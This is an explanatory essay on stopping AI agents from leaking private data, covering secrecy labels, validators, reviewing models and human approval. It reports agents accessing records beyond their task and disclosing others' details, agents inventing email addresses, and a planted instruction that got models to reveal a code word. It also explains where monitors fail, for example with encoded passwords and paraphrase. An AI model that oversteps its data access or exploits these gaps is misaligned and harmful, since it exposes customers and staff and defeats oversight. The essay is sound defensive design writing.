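GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out a version of this for GitHub's agents. Every piece of data, every destination and the agent itself carry a secrecy label, which is a set of tags that name private sources. Two rules compare the labels:

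- **Reading:** The agent's label must contain every tag on the data.
- **Writing:** The destination's label must contain every tag on the agent.

Suppose the shop keeps its server logs in a private repository, `shop/payments`, and its incident notes in a public one, `shop/status`. The agent needs the logs to write a note:

1. The log carries the tag `repo:shop/payments`. The agent may read it only if its own label includes that tag, so the agent's label is {`repo:shop/payments`}.
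2. The agent proposes to write the note to `shop/status`. That repository is public, so its label is the empty set.
3. The empty set doesn't contain `repo:shop/payments`, so the rule refuses the write.

The same note could go into `shop/payments`, whose label contains the tag. The rule doesn't examine the text, so it works equally well on a screenshot, an encoded password or a paraphrase. It is also deterministic, and the program that compares the labels can be very small. A separate program, which GitHub Next calls a guard, decides which tags each piece of data should carry, which is harder than comparing them. If the guard gives a private log an empty label, the rule lets the log go anywhere.

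The rule's main drawback is that it also blocks harmless writes. It would block "Checkout was down for 42 minutes" as well as an excerpt from the log, because the agent had read the log. If the agent has to read the logs to write any note, the shop could never publish a note.

The shop could get around this with two agents. One reads the logs and fills in a short form with the affected service, the severity, and the start and end times. The other sees only the form and writes the public note. Someone still has to approve removing the secrecy tag from the form's contents, but this is a much smaller decision than approving free text. With eight services, three severities, and start and end times recorded to the minute, the form has about 50 million possible contents, which is far too few to carry a paragraph of the log. The public note will be less informative.

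When GitHub Next published its account, the system tracked secrecy labels but didn't yet use them to block writes. The worked example therefore shows how the rule is meant to work, and there are no measurements of how many leaks it stops or how much legitimate work it blocks.

Other designs label individual pieces of data. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking sensitive data when the agent reads it and blocking any tool call that would send it to an unauthorised destination. Its example is an agent that loads passwords from a settings file while fixing a program and later includes them in an email. It is a position paper and doesn't test the proposal. Finer labels would block fewer harmless notes, but they are harder to maintain because a model mixes everything it has read and doesn't record which source each sentence came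 from.

### Images and encoded text

The validator can run text recognition on screenshots like those in the PixelLeak cases and search the extracted text. However, text recognition may misread small or blurred words, and it doesn't help with a photograph of a customer.

A text check can also miss encoded data. Base64 converts three characters at a time, so the text before a password can change the password's encoded form. On its own, `sunflower` becomes `c3VuZmxvd2Vy`, but `shop:sunflower` becomes `c2hvcDpzdW5mbG93ZXI=`. A search for the encoded password would miss the second string. The validator therefore has to decode suspicious strings and open compressed files and office documents before searching them.

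It can do this only for formats it knows, and one file may contain another. For incident notes, accepting only plain text and refusing any attachment would be safer, but customers wouldn't see a screenshot even when it would help them.

### Keeping the data away from the agent

An agent can't leak data it has never received, whatever format it writes in. If the shop wants screenshots of its billing page, the agent can take them from a test copy with invented customers. GitHub applies the same principle to credentials. It runs the agent in a separate container, behind a firewall, because an agent with a shell could otherwise find secrets in configuration files and logs and post them in encoded form.

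Withholding data works only if the agent can't fetch it. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that filled in web forms for job applications, product returns, travel bookings and medical appointments. Each agent received a summary that lacked one item the form required. It could also access records it wasn't supposed to use, such as the user's order history. The form also encouraged the agent to add optional information.

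Many agents searched for the missing item and then submitted other information they found along the way. Across three agent programs and six models, the completed forms contained 38.6% of the protected details about other people, such as relatives and travel companions. The agents scored 36.2% for disclosing excess information about the user, on a scale that combines the amount disclosed with its sensitivity.

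These figures depend on a strict definition, because Cheong and colleagues count every optional field an agent fills in as a violation. On the medical form, agents gave family contacts in nearly every completed run, even without encouragement. Contextual integrity would suggest judging these disclosures less harshly, since doctors' offices commonly ask for a relative's number.

Instructions helped less than removing access probably would have. The researchers told the agents which sources to use and which fields to leave blank. This raised the share of runs that finished without a leak from 10.3% to 23.3%, but only 29.8% of runs finished at all. (The paper's introduction states that 77% of completed tasks still leaked under these instructions. Its own averages imply about 22%, so the higher figure seems to include unfinished runs.)

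Agents may also make up information they aren't given. In the job application, three of the six models made up an email address in every run when the summary didn't contain one. If the shop withholds the time of an outage, it should make that field optional and tell the agent to leave it blank.

#### Removing first and validating afterwards

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, compared removing private data with merely telling the model to ignore it. In one of their three tests, a model received documents from two customers and a question about only one of them. The other customer's document contained a code word and an instruction to reveal it. Two small Qwen3 models each attempted eight such tasks under each condition:

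| Protection | Runs that revealed the code word, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Markers around the documents and a statement that they are only data | 9 |
| Removal of the other customer's code word | 0 |

Sixteen runs are too few to show that the markers made things worse. The finding of zero leaks is more dependable, because a model that never saw the code word could reveal it only by guessing. The test counted only exact copies of the code word, so it would have missed paraphrases, and Alpay and Alpay didn't test disguised encodings.

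They also derive a bound that shows how removal and validation work together:

chance of a leak ≤ r × (q + (1 − q) × δ)

Here, q is the chance that removal fails and leaves the secret visible to the model, δ is the chance that the model produces the secret even when removal succeeds, and r is the chance that the validator misses a leak in the model's output. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the model always leaks a secret it can see.

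Suppose removal fails in 10% of cases, the model guesses the secret in 0.1% of the rest, and the validator misses 20% of leaks. The chance of a leak is then at most 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 2%. It would be about 10% with removal alone and 20% with the validator alone.

The calculation is correct only if r describes the leaks that got past removal. If the shop uses the same list of patterns for both steps, any password the patterns fail to remove from the log will also pass the validator, so r for those passwords is close to 100% and the second step adds almost nothing. For the same reason, a scanner's recall on ordinary leaks can't simply go into the formula. The shop would do better to remove data by its source, for example by withholding whole folders, and then check the text for patterns. Alpay and Alpay didn't measure r, so the bound is a guide to design, and nobody has confirmed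 it for a complete system.

### Paraphrase and reviewing models

Suppose the agent reads an internal message that Lena Hartwig is in hospital after an operation. It then writes in the public note that the repair took longer because "our usual database engineer is recovering from surgery". The sentence contains no name, address or number, and it shares few words with the message. Anyone who knows the shop's staff can still tell who the engineer is.

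A second model can review the note for meaning. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes such a reviewer in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which runs after the agent has finished and before the publishing job starts. It reads the workflow's purpose along with the proposed text and code changes, and reports whether it finds a hidden instruction, a leaked secret or malicious code. By default, publication stops if the reviewer finds any of these or if the reviewer itself fails.

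In this system, a "secret" means a credential, so the shop would have to add its own instruction about employees' health. By default, the reviewer also uses the same AI engine as the agent, so it may miss the same problems the agent missed. GitHub lists false positives among the known problems but gives no error rates.

Cheong and colleagues did measure a reviewing model, in a design they call Submission-Time Verification. Just before the agent submits a form, GPT-5.5 compares the entries with the summary that the user provided:

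1. It works out which fields the form requires and lets all of those through.
2. It checks whether the content of each optional field follows from the summary.
3. It clears any optional field whose content doesn't.

The researchers tried this with three models on the four types of form, ten times each:

| | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Score for excess information about the user | 32.4% | 1.2% |
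| Protected details disclosed about other people | 43.9% | 1.4% |
| Tasks completed | 65% | 65% |

The reviewer only has to decide whether a fact is in the approved summary, which is easier than recognising private information and should work for reworded facts too. However, the scores for the user's own information came from a search for known keywords, so a thorough paraphrase might not have counted as a leak. In a separate check of 200 runs, the automatic scores agreed closely with human judgement, which suggests that few leaks were missed this way.

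Task completion stayed the same because the reviewer never changes a required field. The remaining leaks were in those fields. In the job application, GPT-5.4 put an employer's name into the required description of the applicant's experience, although the summary didn't mention it.

This exemption would let nearly everything through at the shop, because an incident note consists mostly of one required field, its body. The shop could instead have the reviewer compare every sentence with a list of approved facts and return the note if any sentence goes beyond them. The sentence about surgery would fail that test. But a refusal could now leave a task undone, and the experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

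A reviewing model is slower and less consistent than a fixed rule. It also needs access to the private data it protects, so the shop has to trust whoever runs the model.

### Facts that identify someone in combination

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that date of birth, sex and postcode together identify most people in the United States. Each fact alone identifies almost nobody. For example, in a country of 80 million people with ages spread evenly over 80 years, about 2,700 share any given date of birth.

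The combination of postcode, birth date and sex is much more revealing than any of them alone. Suppose 10,000 people live in one postcode area. Eighty years contain about 29,200 possible birth dates, so with two sexes there are 58,400 combinations, nearly six for each resident. If every combination were equally likely, each resident would have about an 84% chance of being the only one in the area with theirs. Real ages are less evenly distributed, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

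The shop's agent could publish such a combination without any single write looking suspicious. Over three weeks, it might post these comments about a bug:

- "Customer 4821 didn't get the discount for her 40th birthday on 14 May."
- "Customer 4821 sees the wrong delivery charge for postcode 01067."
- "This is now fixed for customer 4821."

The first comment gives a date of birth and a sex, and the second adds the postcode. A validator that checks each comment separately has no reason to stop the second one, since a postcode is harmless in most bug reports.

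The validator can catch a leak spread across several texts only if it has a record of what the shop has already published about each customer, and that record is itself sensitive. The validator also has to link "the customer from last week" to customer 4821, and it can't account for what other websites reveal about her.

It is often easier to make the facts less precise. If the comments gave only the customer's year of birth, sex and postcode, about 62 people in the example would match. Leaving out the postcode would be better still, unless the programmer needs it to find the bug. Lahjouji and Colaco describe this as a general limitation, since a change strong enough to protect someone may also spoil the task.

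The survey lists which protections apply to each type of leak. It distinguishes between facts that somebody can infer from what an agent reveals and facts that emerge only when several of the agent's outputs are combined. It assesses information-flow control as the only method that covers both combined outputs and inference over a whole session. It rates the method as "emerging", meaning that researchers have some results with agents but the method isn't yet mature.

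This finding is a preprint's interpretation of the literature, not an experimental result. The preprint also reports finding no benchmark that follows an agent through databases, documents, tools and memory under a single privacy policy, so the claim is hard to test. For customer 4821, labels would help only if every fact about her carried a tag with her number and a rule limited how many of those facts could become public. If the shop had labelled each fact "public", the combination would pass. The tags would also have to last for weeks, and Qu and colleagues propose marks on sensitive data that persist from one session to the next.

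### What a monitor can guarantee

There is also a mathematical limit on what a validator can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a single run of a program and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be put right by anything that follows.

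"Never publish Lena Hartwig's email address" is a safety property because the monitor can halt the agent just before it publishes the address. "Every outage eventually gets a note" is not a safety property. The agent could always write the note later, so the monitor can never declare a violation.

"The output reveals nothing about the secret" is beyond such a monitor for a different reason. Clarkson and Schneider explain in *Hyperproperties* (2010) that this requirement concerns several runs at once. Suppose a confidential report tells the agent whether an outage was an ordinary fault or an attack, and the agent would write these notes:

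| The confidential report | The public note |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fault | "Checkout failed for 42 minutes. No customer data was affected." |
| Attack | "Checkout failed for 42 minutes." |

Neither note mentions an attack, and either would be harmless if the agent wrote it in both cases. But regular readers will notice when the usual sentence is missing. To detect the leak, a validator would have to compare the note with what the agent would have written from a different report, which a single run doesn't show.

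Practical checks are still useful despite this limit. When an agent pastes a password or an address into a note, it breaks a simple safety property, and a validator can stop it. We can't tell from the theorem how common other leaks are.

A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule in place of the one it can't check. "An agent that has read the confidential report may not write anything public" is a safety property, and GitHub's secrecy rule has this form. Such a rule keeps the agent from revealing the report's contents in a note, but it also blocks notes that would have been the same whether or not the agent had read the report. Even then, readers may learn something from the absence of a note.

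Before putting the agent to work, the shop could also give it invented reports, some of an attack and some of a fault, and look for consistent differences between the notes it writes. Alpay and Alpay's tests similarly pair each task that contains forbidden material with the same task without it. Such tests can find a leak but can't prove that there are none, because they cover only the cases that somebody thought to try. A model's wording may also vary by chance, so each case needs many runs.

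### The order of checks and the role of a person

If the shop combines several of these protections, it has to decide which to run first. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes starting with the most predictable check and using the others only for cases that it leaves open. His program, OpenParallax, has four stages:

1. Fixed rules allow or refuse an action based on its type and the files it affects. This takes less than a millisecond.
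2. A set of 37 patterns and a trained classifier examine the action together, and either can block it. This takes about two seconds.
3. A separate model judges doubtful actions. It sees only the proposed action and not the agent's conversation, so the agent can't talk it round. This also takes about two seconds.
4. A person decides what is still unclear. If nobody answers within five minutes, the program refuses the action.

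An error at any stage also leads to a refusal. Fokou tested the program by feeding it 280 harmful actions without using an agent. Its default configuration blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. Its strictest configuration blocked all 280, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

The default result probably overstates how well the program works. Early tests revealed gaps in the rules, and Fokou closed them before measuring the final rates, apparently on the same set of cases. Fifty legitimate actions are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate, because a check that wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate actions would still have about an 8% chance of blocking none of the 50. The harmful actions represented attacks, so the results don't show how well the program catches accidental leaks.

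OpenParallax's default configuration switches off the classifier for seven types of action, including writing files and sending emails, because the classifier had learned to recognise malicious instructions and kept mistaking ordinary text for them. OpenParallax also attaches secrecy labels to files, but Fokou reports no separate result for these. The labels depend partly on file locations and text patterns, so private text that matches neither may go unlabelled.

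In OpenParallax, a fixed rule can approve an action immediately, skipping the later stages. That is reasonable for reading a harmless file. For public notes, the shop should change this so that an early check can refuse the write but not approve it, since a note can pass every pattern check and still describe an employee's operation.

Fokou's test of the last stage used simulated human replies, so it shows that requests reached that stage but not that people make good decisions there. Cheong and colleagues doubt that approval just before submission helps much, because the form looks complete by then and the person may simply confirm it. The agent has also already read the private records, so approval comes too late to keep them out of its working memory. Cheong and colleagues recommend asking a person before the agent opens a sensitive source.

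The shop could ask at both points. Before the agent opens the confidential report, somebody can decide whether the note needs it. Before publication, the reviewer should see more than the finished text, because a person reading only the text would miss the same things a pattern misses. Reviewers could more easily notice a private plan or a revealing combination of details if they also saw which sources the agent had read, who the note was for and what earlier posts said about the same customer. This takes longer than glancing at a note, so the shop has time for it only when a note draws on private sources. The reviewer must also know the people involved, because only someone who knows the shop's staff would recognise Lena Hartwig in "our usual database engineer".
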